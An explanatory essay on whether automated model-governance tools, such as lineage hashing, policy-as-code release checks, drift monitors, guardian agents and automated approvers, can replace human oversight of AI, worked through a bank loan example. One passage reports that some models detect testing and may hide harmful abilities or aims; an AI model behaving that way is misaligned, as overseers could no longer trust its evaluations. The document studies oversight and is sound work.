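# Whether automated model-governance tools can replace human oversight of AI systems

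## What model-governance tools do and what human oversight means

A model-governance tool is software that records, tests, monitors or restricts AI models on an organisation's behalf. Human oversight means people monitoring, reviewing, overriding or stopping an AI system. Both involve checking what a model does and acting on the results. Organisations have reason to want the software because a model can get worse without any visible fault. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's predictions may decline while processor load and memory use look normal. Whether the software can replace the people depends on the tool, the human role and what "replace" means.

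### A loan model from training to retirement

A bank might use a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April, describes the usual stages of developing and using such a model. Developers state its purpose, choose the data and test what they build. Validation, a critical review of whether the model works and what its limits are, generally comes before first use. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it relies on it.

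Developers produce many versions of a model during training. The model registry catalogues the bank's models, with their versions, owners, data and approval status. Each version has an entry that staff can look up later. The entry includes the version's lineage, which is the record of the data, code and settings that produced it. Some systems add a digital fingerprint of every file so that staff can detect later changes.

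Bias detection can begin before a model exists. One system in the review by Nirujan and colleagues searches data tables for links between a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and an outcome, such as loan approval. Once a model exists, a bias-detection tool uses its decisions and each applicant's group label to calculate a fairness metric, a number that compares results across groups, such as the ratio of approval rates.

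The release check, which comes next, takes in evidence about a candidate version (test scores, fairness metrics, lineage) and either passes or blocks it. Its rules are policy-as-code, meaning they are written so that a computer can check them and block whatever fails. For the loan model, they might require an error rate below a set figure on last year's loans, a ratio of approval rates between women and men of at least 0.8, and a validation report signed by someone outside the development team. In one design that Nirujan and colleagues describe, a version advances only if the required evidence satisfies the rules, so a missing report blocks it just as a bad one does. Another design adjusts the rules to the risk and requires human approval for high-risk models, so the release check can itself bring a person into the decision.

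After release, a monitoring tool takes in live applications, the model's scores and, once they are known, the repayments, and produces measures of change and alerts. It looks for drift, which is a change after release in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Because repayments arrive slowly, for the first months the tool can do little more than compare this month's applicants with those in the training data, which doesn't show whether the scores are right.

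Eventually the model no longer fits its market, and the bank adjusts, rebuilds or withdraws it. Some tools can do this without human help, and one system in the review quarantines or revokes a model that breaks a fairness threshold. The registry then marks the version as retired but keeps the entry, because an applicant may dispute a refusal much later and the bank will need to know which version scored her.

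People appear throughout this story in the regulators' version of it. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made. It also describes sound practice as naming the individuals responsible for each main activity. The tools supply these people with material. (The guidance is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.)

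### Where the tools came from

The idea of keeping an inventory of models and testing each one owes a good deal to bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a bulletin on credit-scoring models in 1997 and broader guidance with the Federal Reserve in 2011. Its April 2026 text, *Model Risk Management*, describes both documents and replaces them.

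Release checks came instead from DevOps, the automated testing and release already used by software companies that update their products frequently. Machine-learning teams extended the practice to models under the name MLOps. Free code libraries such as Fairlearn and AIF360 brought in fairness metrics, which they compute from a model's results.

The full set of tools is much rarer in practice than the loan story suggests. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects that found far wider use of lightweight tools for logging experiments than of drift monitors. A second analysis, of 85 projects that already used fairness, privacy or explanation libraries, found that developers rarely logged the fairness results. These figures may understate what regulated firms such as banks do, because they come from open-source projects. But the research literature is similarly uneven.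 Many of the 44 studies in the review propose a design or a prototype, but few follow one through long use in a working organisation, and human oversight gets less attention than audit records and compliance. It is also uncertain which studies belong in the review, since the two reviewers who screened full texts initially agreed only weakly on what to include (0.28, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

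### AI agents and the automated approver

The loan model produces one score per application. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions that it chooses itself. Suppose the bank gives an agent the whole application to handle. The agent reads the payslips, queries a credit bureau, asks the applicant for a missing document, runs the loan model, drafts an offer and sends it. Any of these steps can do harm, even if the score is sound.

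*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's work changed as AI systems moved from risk scores to generated text to agents. With a risk score, the overseer judged whether a single output was correct. With generated text, there was often no one right answer to check against. Agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

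The tools' job has widened accordingly, from checking a version once before release to checking actions as they happen. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this as a move from access control to "action control". Access control settles which data a system may read, while action control also settles what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. They insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution apart. This matters in the loan case because the old model only predicted, while the agent may do all four. Vendors now sell products to meet this need. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026), Microsoft has outlined an architecture that connects written policies with enforcement, continuous evaluation and audit evidence for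 agents in operation.

The last kind of tool is the automated approver, a program that decides in place of a person whether to allow or block another AI system's actions. The program is often an AI model, and it bases each decision on the proposed action and some of the context. At the bank, it might let the agent request a payslip but stop it from sending an offer above a set amount. An automated approver does work that a person used to do, whereas a registry or a drift monitor mostly does work that no loan officer ever did by hand.

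Financial regulators are still working out what to ask of agents. The American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and the OCC says the agencies plan to request information on them. Singapore's central bank has gone further with its guidelines of October 2026, which apply to all AI technologies and take effect in October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). However, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the bank intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what else agents require.

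### Three places for a human overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Its effectiveness is measured by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The definition requires people but treats software support as optional. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls oversight "meaningful" if the person can substantively improve decisions and "effective" if outcomes do improve.

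The person's position in the process matters as much. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, but writers use such labels loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, clear up much of the confusion by asking whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing.

If an action cannot go ahead without a person's approval, that person is a gate. At the bank, for example, no offer goes out until a loan officer approves it. The officer remains a gate even when approval becomes routine, but routine makes this gate weaker because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

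The person is a switch if the output goes out by default but they can stop or change it. For example, the offer goes out after an hour unless the officer vetoes it. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to veto changes the person's role in kind, because doing nothing blocks the offer under approval but releases it under veto. Older scales of automation treat veto as only one step more automatic than approval. An officer who watches and rightly doesn't intervene is still overseeing. An auditor who reads the logs every Friday is also overseeing, though she can only improve next week's decisions.

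The third place for human oversight is upstream. A credit committee sets the agent's aims and limits before it starts, including the largest loan it may offer, the grounds on which it may never refuse, and the cases it must pass to a person. Baum and Laux class this as a form of the on-the-loop role, provided the committee can inspect what happened and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit is design rather than oversight. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents make upstream oversight indispensable. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving every reply would remove the benefit of delegating, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would learn of some harms too late. They don't want upstream oversight to stand alone, so they think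 the limits should include the conditions under which the agent stops and a person steps in.

Different people usually hold these positions, though one person can hold several. An institution often holds the upstream position. Institutional oversight means that an organisation or public body decides whether and how a system may be used, and gives reasons that can be reviewed. For the bank, this includes deciding not to automate lending at all.

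### Three questions inside "replace"

"Can the tools replace human oversight?" runs together three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One can test whether a tool can do the checking by giving a loan officer and a program the same cases and comparing their miss rates and false alarm rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer or check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. The program may well have the lower rate on both measures.

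Suppose the loan model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 0.75, below the required 0.8, so the release check blocks the model. The program applied the rule correctly, but somebody had to choose this ratio over other fairness metrics, decide which groups to compare, and set the threshold at 0.8. Principles such as fairness do not themselves specify what to measure or when to intervene, as Nirujan and colleagues observe. Governance frameworks also show little agreement on which principle should yield when two conflict. A program could propose a threshold too, but its accuracy in computing ratios would be no evidence that the threshold was a good one, because there is no set of correct thresholds to test it against. If the bank built such a set from its committee's past rulings, the committee would still be setting the standard.

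*Can a tool be answerable for the result?* Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused wants reasons and a remedy, and a low miss rate gives her neither. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. On that view, better checking reduces how often deployers have to answer for something but does not remove their duty to do so. Others may reject this philosophical position, but Singapore's regulator applies something close to it. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), financial firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even where a third party built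 or runs it.

The same separation also weakens some defences of human review. A loan officer can be formally accountable but bad at catching errors, and the EDPS warns against adding a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Answering no to the third question also doesn't mean that a person must approve every loan. If a program catches more bad decisions than the officer who approves loans, the bank has a reason to remove the officer from that step, but it still needs someone to set the limits and someone to answer the applicant.

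## Three positions on replacing human oversight

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a person who must approve hundreds of AI outputs a day will check few of them properly. They disagree about the remedy. Some would hand the checking to software, some would redesign the work so that people can check well, and some would have an institution decide, before anyone switches a system on, whether to use it at all. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and even committed supporters of automation leave some decisions to people.

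### Automate the checking

The commercial case for automation comes from *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025), a press release from Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers. Businesses are moving towards systems in which many agents exchange messages at great speed, and Gartner analyst Avivah Litan argues that "humans cannot keep up with the potential for errors and malicious activities". For example, an agent might act on manipulated data, or a thief might steal its login details. Gartner proposes using guardian agents, which are AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

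Gartner describes three uses for guardian agents. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do and refer problems to a person or another AI system. Protectors change or block an agent's actions while it runs, which makes them automated approvers. At the bank, a reviewer might check the offer letter, a monitor might detect that the agent has queried the credit bureau forty times about one applicant, and a protector might then cut off the agent's access.

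The wider argument is that agents act quickly, human reviewers suffer from approval fatigue, and software does not tire. These points show that human review is weak, but they do not settle whether software can replace it, because a program that never tires can still make the same mistake ten thousand times. The program must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones at least as well as a person does under realistic conditions, and Gartner's release contains no miss rates or false alarm rates.

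The figures in Gartner's release are about adoption. In a poll of 147 technology leaders at a Gartner webinar in May 2025, 24% had deployed a few AI agents and 4% had deployed more than a dozen. Such limited deployment is weak support for a claim that people were falling behind, though a single busy agent can produce more actions than anyone can read. The release also refers clients to Gartner's research on how to use guardian agents, and according to The Hacker News (2026), Gartner published its first guide to the guardian-agent market in February 2026. Gartner earns money by advising on this market, so its forecasts are poor evidence that the products work.

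Gartner took a more careful position a year later. *Uniform Governance Across AI Agents Will Lead to Enterprise AI Agent Failure* (2026) distinguishes agents that only read data, agents that advise, agents that act once a person has approved each action, and agents that act alone within set limits. It warns that time pressure and approval fatigue can mean human approval provides only "a false sense of safety". With fully autonomous agents, people review exceptions, logs and overall results, while circuit breakers halt any agent that crosses a threshold. Gartner would therefore automate the checks, but "accountability for outcomes remains with the organization". It also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident.

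Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and expect algorithms to eventually replace human overseers in governing legal compliance. Human assessment is expensive, and modern AI systems may combine dozens of models from different suppliers. Above all, the systems change so often that by the time human assessors have finished with one, its developers have probably altered it again.

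Marino and Lane propose two programs to do the work. The Inspector examines an AI system and reports any breach of the law in enough detail to act on, naming the faulty dataset and the provision it violates. The Mechanic then repairs the system, perhaps by filtering the data and retraining the model, and the Inspector checks it again. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, the software can pause the AI system. Marino and Lane want the repaired version to be ready for release without human testing, because waiting for a person would make the process much slower.

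*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models assess compliance, cites estimates that a human assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system, as much as 17% of a project's total expense. These figures support automation less than they seem to, because a bank that updates its loan model twice a year can spare an assessor for two and a half days. The argument is much stronger for a system that changes every week, or for a company that runs several hundred systems.

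The proposal is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that existing programs like the Inspector examine either documents or models and data, but not all of them together. The design also relies on people for two important tasks. The developer sets the thresholds at which the Mechanic must abandon a repair, for instance because reducing bias has lowered accuracy too much. Human experts write the answers that a benchmark would use to score the Inspector.

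Some legal scholars hold a milder version of the view. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run safety tests, monitor for incidents and file reports, possibly faster, more reliably and more cheaply than compliance staff. They suggest that some laws should take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their sample clause, for a law on models that could help someone engineer a pathogen, requires a tool with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each and a price of no more than $10,000 per evaluation. This is useful because it makes "good enough to take over" measurable. The same clause requires a readable summary for human review, and O'Keefe and Frazier think many governance tasks "should remain exclusively human". They also expect more of the cost of compliance to remain after automation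 than Ohm (2025) does in *Toward Compliance Zero*.

Others would reduce human oversight gradually, as trust in the systems grows. In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners treated human approval as the present default, but many expected to move towards supervision from a distance. One, who spoke about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. By the same reasoning, people could step back further if developers became better at alignment, which means making a model's aims match what people intend.

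It is hard to know when a system has earned autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also describes agents gaining autonomy through demonstrated performance. But it warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may then hide harmful abilities or aims, so a model that performs well under observation may not do so when unobserved. Leading developers already use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and the contributors worry that people may struggle to verify the overseeing AI.

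### Help people to check

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, recognises the same failures of human review but still asks organisations to keep meaningful human control over agents. Its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* warns of greater automation bias towards systems that have performed reliably in the past. The long good record that persuades some practitioners to remove human review therefore also makes reviewers less likely to check. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants organisations to choose the points in an agent's work that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly to see whether it still works.

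At the bank, an auditor could slip a few bad offers into the loan officer's queue each month and count how many she caught.

This approach can succeed only if human judgment adds something that the tools lack. It also depends on reviewers' failures coming mainly from their working conditions (too many cases, too little information, no real authority to say no) rather than from something that no design can fix.

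Researchers who study people at work have begun to describe better conditions for overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that somebody has to design, which most earlier work overlooked. The overseer is typically an expert in the subject or a specialist in detecting AI failures, and either may trust the system too much or redo all the work by hand. For the loan officer, job design would cover how many files she sees in an hour and whether a veto hurts her productivity figures. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that long use of AI wears down the skills oversight depends on, want developers to give overseers' needs the same weight as agents' capabilities.

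Darapaneni and colleagues would match the form of oversight to the stakes, requiring human approval of individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. For someone watching for exceptions, the tools need to provide a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. For someone reviewing overall results, they need to provide a record of what the agent did, because a log of its predictions is not enough.

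The overseer's own decisions need a record too. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, notes that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, but far fewer can show what the clinician saw or whether intervention was still possible. One commenter predicted that AI agents would collect this evidence and do much of the supervision. Another objected that software can confirm that a person made a decision but cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded. Forum comments are weak evidence of how organisations behave, but the second comment is a good description of how this position divides the work between tools that gather evidence and people who judge it.

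In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that follows this pattern. One AI agent looks for gaps in a system's technical controls under the EU's AI Act, and another ranks possible fixes by relevance, regulatory fit and effort. The tool is meant to spare experts much of the searching while keeping them in the loop. They compared it with four other automatic methods on nine AI systems. This comparison can rank the software, but it can't show whether experts who use the tool reach better conclusions, which is the evidence needed to make the case for supporting overseers.

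A harder problem may remain even with better design. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because they only need to ask whether its output makes sense in the wider context. But general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself. An officer who wants to check an AI summary of a long case file has to read the file, so the summary saves her very little time. On this argument, organisations get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax oversight. Supporters of better design can fairly reply that checkpoints take less work than full review, but someone must then decide which outputs to leave unchecked.

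### Decide first whether to use the system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that much of this effort is misdirected. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. By this definition, a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score is exercising human oversight, but a city council that decides whether courts may use the score is not. Green wants more decisions like the council's.

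He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned disputed American risk assessments used in criminal justice and child welfare. He found three approaches:

- Twenty documents restrict "solely" automated decisions. The best-known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant. Twelve of the documents also let people ask for human review afterwards.
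- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases.
- Seven demand "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that overseers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies require. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without real review. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they know when to do so, and Green cites American judges who often overruled recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Requiring "meaningful" review helps little more, because explanations can increase people's trust in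 an algorithm even when it is wrong. However, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many errors of a child-welfare tool. Green also sees a structural reason for pessimism. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve human oversight. He considers it an open empirical question how good that oversight can get.

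The other flaw is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them and is useless if it is not allowed to change any.

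Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible, because they chose to use it. His objection would still apply with better reviewers, because a reliable human check makes it harder for critics to argue that nobody should use a system that is unjust even when it is accurate.

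In the first stage of Green's two-stage remedy, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Green rules out some uses entirely, including facial recognition by police, however accurate it becomes. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as shown by rigorous tests and openness about its code and data. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm is used only where research shows that it helps them.

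An agency that plans to rely on a human check must also show that the check works. Green suggests laboratory tests of people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. Until such evidence exists, regulators should assume the check is ineffective.

The agency must then publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before using the algorithm. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would extend notice-and-comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must take account of public comments. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* applies a similar idea to Congress.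 If a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a government department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head, whom the Senate must confirm.

Green rejects reliance on individual reviewers but opposes full automation. He says the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight" and let algorithms run alone. He also does not want governments to give up algorithms altogether.

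Green's proposal also has difficulties. An approval covers a system as it was on the day it was approved, so the rapid change that Marino and Lane emphasise is a problem for city councils as well as compliance officers. Green asks for continued monitoring, but if a system changes quickly, much of that monitoring would presumably have to be automated. Councils can also approve systems out of habit, and Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. He also wrote mainly about governments. A private bank has no council, and the nearest equivalents are its regulator and its credit committee.

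### Where the positions part

The three positions lead to different expectations on four points.

| Point of dispute | Automate the checking | Help people to check | Decide first whether to use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can tools establish? | Most of what compliance requires, once they have full and current information | Evidence that a person still has to interpret | How accurate and fair an algorithm is, but not whether anyone should use it |
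| Can software settle ethical trade-offs? | Often, within thresholds that people set | No, people must judge the high-stakes cases | No, a publicly accountable body must decide |
| Who catches more errors? | Software, by a margin that grows with volume | People with good tools and a manageable workload | Rarely the lone reviewer; each pairing of person and algorithm needs its own test |
| Who answers for a failure? | The organisation, which can show that its controls worked as designed | The organisation, with named people who had real power to intervene | The leaders and vendors who chose the system |

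The conclusions a governance tool can reach depend largely on the information it receives. Marino and Lane's Inspector needs complete and current facts about every part of an AI system, including parts from outside suppliers. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying those facts without direct access to the supplier's data or model is an unsolved problem.

Trade-offs are harder to test. Marino and Lane's benchmark scores the Inspector against expert judgments, so it works only if most legal duties have a clear right answer. If experts can't agree whether a loan model is fair enough, there is no agreed answer to score the Inspector against, and Marino and Lane accept that such cases would put the whole project in doubt. Independent experts could assess the same systems to show how often they disagree.

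Error-catching is the easiest to study, and Anthropic has already compared people with an automated approver. But a poor result for human reviewers may not persuade those who want to support them, who can blame the design of the reviewers' work. Supporters of automation can likewise respond to a poor result by pointing to next year's model. Green's position is easier to test. He says that human oversight should count as ineffective until someone proves otherwise, so good trials in which ordinary staff reliably caught an algorithm's errors would count directly against his pessimism, though not against his objection to unjust systems.

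Gartner and Green agree more on accountability than their recommendations suggest, because both leave the organisation answerable. The sharper dispute is over what an organisation may offer in its defence. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a firm that properly uses an approved compliance tool might be presumed to have obeyed the law unless a regulator shows otherwise, or might even be protected from negligence suits. Such a rule would reward firms for installing checks that work. It could also let them deflect questions about why they used the system at all by pointing to the tool, as Green thinks they now do by pointing to human reviewers.

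## What version tracking and monitoring can establish

Software can verify with near certainty whether the model now scoring a bank's loan applicants is the version that the validators approved. Whether the scores are right is harder to establish because it depends on who repays, which the bank learns late for borrowers and never learns for the applicants it refused.

### How lineage ties a live model to an approved one

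Lineage tools fingerprint files by hashing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

For a new version of the loan model, the process might run like this:

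1. The software separately hashes the training data, the code, the settings and the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training).
2. It joins the data hash to the code hash and hashes the pair. It does the same with the settings and the weights, then hashes the two results together. Engineers call the final string the Merkle root.
3. The validators approve the version under that root, and the bank stores the root where developers cannot rewrite it.
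4. At release, and as often as the bank likes afterwards, the software recomputes the root from the files and compares it with the stored one.

If someone edits one applicant's income in the training data, the data hash changes, which changes the hash of the pair and then the root. Staff can then compare the lower hashes to find which file differs. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system that keeps the root on a distributed ledger, a record copied across many computers so that no single party can alter it unnoticed.

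A match shows that the files in use are the approved files. A person could not check this by inspection, because a large model may have billions of weights.

But a match does not show that the approval was sound. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter in its data code was excluding a quarter of its data. A lineage tool would have hashed that filter along with everything else and reported a match every day.

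The record may also be incomplete, since the root covers only the files someone included. If the credit bureau changes how it calculates a debt figure, or an analyst raises the minimum score in a separate program that turns scores into offers, applicants get different decisions even though every hash still matches. Such rules are common, and one banking practitioner in the focus groups guessed that they outnumbered models by about a hundred to one.

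Hashing the training data and the weights together shows that someone registered them together, but doesn't show that the weights came from that data. Checking this would require retraining the model and comparing the results, and training often doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice.

Other systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues also record which activity produced each item and who approved it. An auditor can search these records to identify the approver quickly, but cannot tell from them how carefully the approver read the validation report.

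### How a rule blocks a release

Policy-as-code puts such records to use. One design in the review links each legal duty to a technical control, each control to a check that a program can run, and each check to the evidence it produces. If the duty is to have models independently validated, the control might be a signed report. The check compares the signature with a list of the model's developers, and the evidence is a stored copy of the result. The bank's rules for the loan model could then look like this:

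```
release only if
    root of the files   =   root that the validators approved
    error rate          <=  0.08
    approval ratio      >=  0.80
    signer of the validation report is not a developer of the model
```

Before each release, a program called a policy engine compares the candidate version's record with the rules. Suppose the new version has the right root, an error rate of 0.06 and an approval ratio of 0.83, but a member of the development team signed the report. The engine refuses the release and lists the failed condition, and the release software does not copy the model to the live server. Even an error rate of 0.02 would not change the result, because the version must meet every condition. The developers have to find an outside validator.

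The check works the same way late on a Friday, with the sales department waiting, as at any other time.

However, the engine can establish only that an outsider signed the report, not that she read it. It takes the error rate as given, so it will pass a figure that developers calculated from badly filtered data. An engineer who can copy files straight to the live server can avoid the check altogether, unless the bank closes that route or keeps recomputing the root after release. Nirujan and colleagues note that the rules can also fall behind changes in regulations, company policy, data and models. No release check can settle who should choose a figure such as 0.80.

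Rules can be wrong from the start as well. A practitioner in the focus groups described configuration changes that were technically valid and left the system running normally, but led to the wrong action. The practitioner meant rules that act on a model's scores, but people also write the code for release rules, which needs review for the same reason.

### Measuring a change in the applicants

A version that passes every check can still meet a different population after release. Banks often measure this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each of several bins with the share that the training data led the bank to expect:

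PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share in bin i, aᵢ is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin can lower the total, and an increase in one bin cannot cancel a decrease in another.

Suppose half the applicants in the training data had low debts and half had high debts, but 70% of this month's applicants have low debts and 30% have high debts.

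- Low debts: (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) = 0.20 × 0.336 = 0.067
- High debts: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.20 × −0.511 = 0.102

The PSI is about 0.17. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary levels, which it credits to Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By this standard the bank's change is small, although a fifth of its applicants have in effect moved from one bin to the other.

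A bank can run the same calculation on the model's scores. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) divides the predicted probabilities of default into ten bins that each held a tenth of the original population, then counts how many new applicants fall into each. The advantage of using scores is that changes that affect the model's output get the most weight.

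The customary levels are rules of thumb that ignore how many applicants the bank has compared. According to the 2023 review, Yurdakul and Naranjo found a better basis. After suitable rescaling, the PSI of two large samples from the same population follows a chi-square distribution, so a bank can calculate how large a value chance alone would produce. With two bins and equal samples, the usual 5% cut-off is about 7.7 divided by the number of applicants in each sample. For 20 applicants that is 0.38, so a PSI of 0.17 could easily be chance. For 10,000 it is 0.0008, so even a shift far too small to matter could be statistically significant. The index also becomes infinite if a bin has applicants in one period and none in the other.

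Different measures can also disagree about the same data. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compared several on records that included energy consumption. One measure, energy distance, reached 0.42 for one variable and flagged drift. Another, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, flagged nothing, with values of 0.07 and 0.08. Both had an alert level of 0.1. (PSI is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added up.)

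Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a framework that helps developers choose between drift measures before release. Developers introduce drift by changing either the inputs or how common each outcome is, then record which measures respond as the model's performance falls. KL divergence could indicate change early, while energy distance rose more steadily as a decline continued. A bank that wants early warning might therefore choose a different measure from one that wants to avoid reacting to a passing fluctuation. Software can run the comparison, but someone has to decide whether late warnings or false alarms are worse for the bank.

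### When the right answers change

Drift in the inputs is easier to detect than drift in how the inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose the loan model simply predicts that everyone with low debts will repay and everyone with high debts will default. In the training data, 90% of the low-debt group repaid and 80% of the high-debt group defaulted, so the model was right 85% of the time. Then a large local employer closes, and only 60% of the low-debt group repay.

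| | Low-debt and high-debt shares | Low-debt applicants who repay | High-debt applicants who default | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50/50 | 90% | 80% | – | 85% |
| Only the applicants change | 70/30 | 90% | 80% | 0.17 | 87% |
| Only the right answers change | 50/50 | 60% | 80% | 0 | 70% |

When the employer closes, the mix of applicants stays the same and the PSI is 0, but accuracy falls to 70%. Testing the scores would not detect the drop either, because a fixed model gives the same scores for the same inputs. In the middle row, the PSI rises into Lewis's range for a small change, but accuracy improves because the bank now sees more of the applicants for whom the model is most accurate.

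Engineers call the change in the last row concept drift. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and vendors' websites, and found only two that monitored it. Changes in inputs and predictions were among the most commonly monitored. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* supports monitoring both the data and the model's performance. It used chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted and that detection depended heavily on sample size. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) treats distinguishing detectable shifts from harmful ones as a separate problem, and examines what action is justified when monitors disagree.

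### Correct answers that arrive late or never

The bank needs to know who repaid to detect concept drift directly. It must wait five years for the full outcome of a five-year loan, though missed payments give earlier clues. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the bank followed the crude model and refused everyone with high debts, it could not fill in the high-debt column of the table at all.

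Several teams described the same problem to Leest and colleagues. Some let the model make predictions for a small group of cases but don't act on them, so that they can see what happens without the model's influence. For the loan model, this would mean lending to some people who the model predicts will default. Other teams said that regulation or business risk prevented such experiments.

In medicine, a warning may lead to treatment that prevents the event it predicted, and the warning then looks like a mistake.

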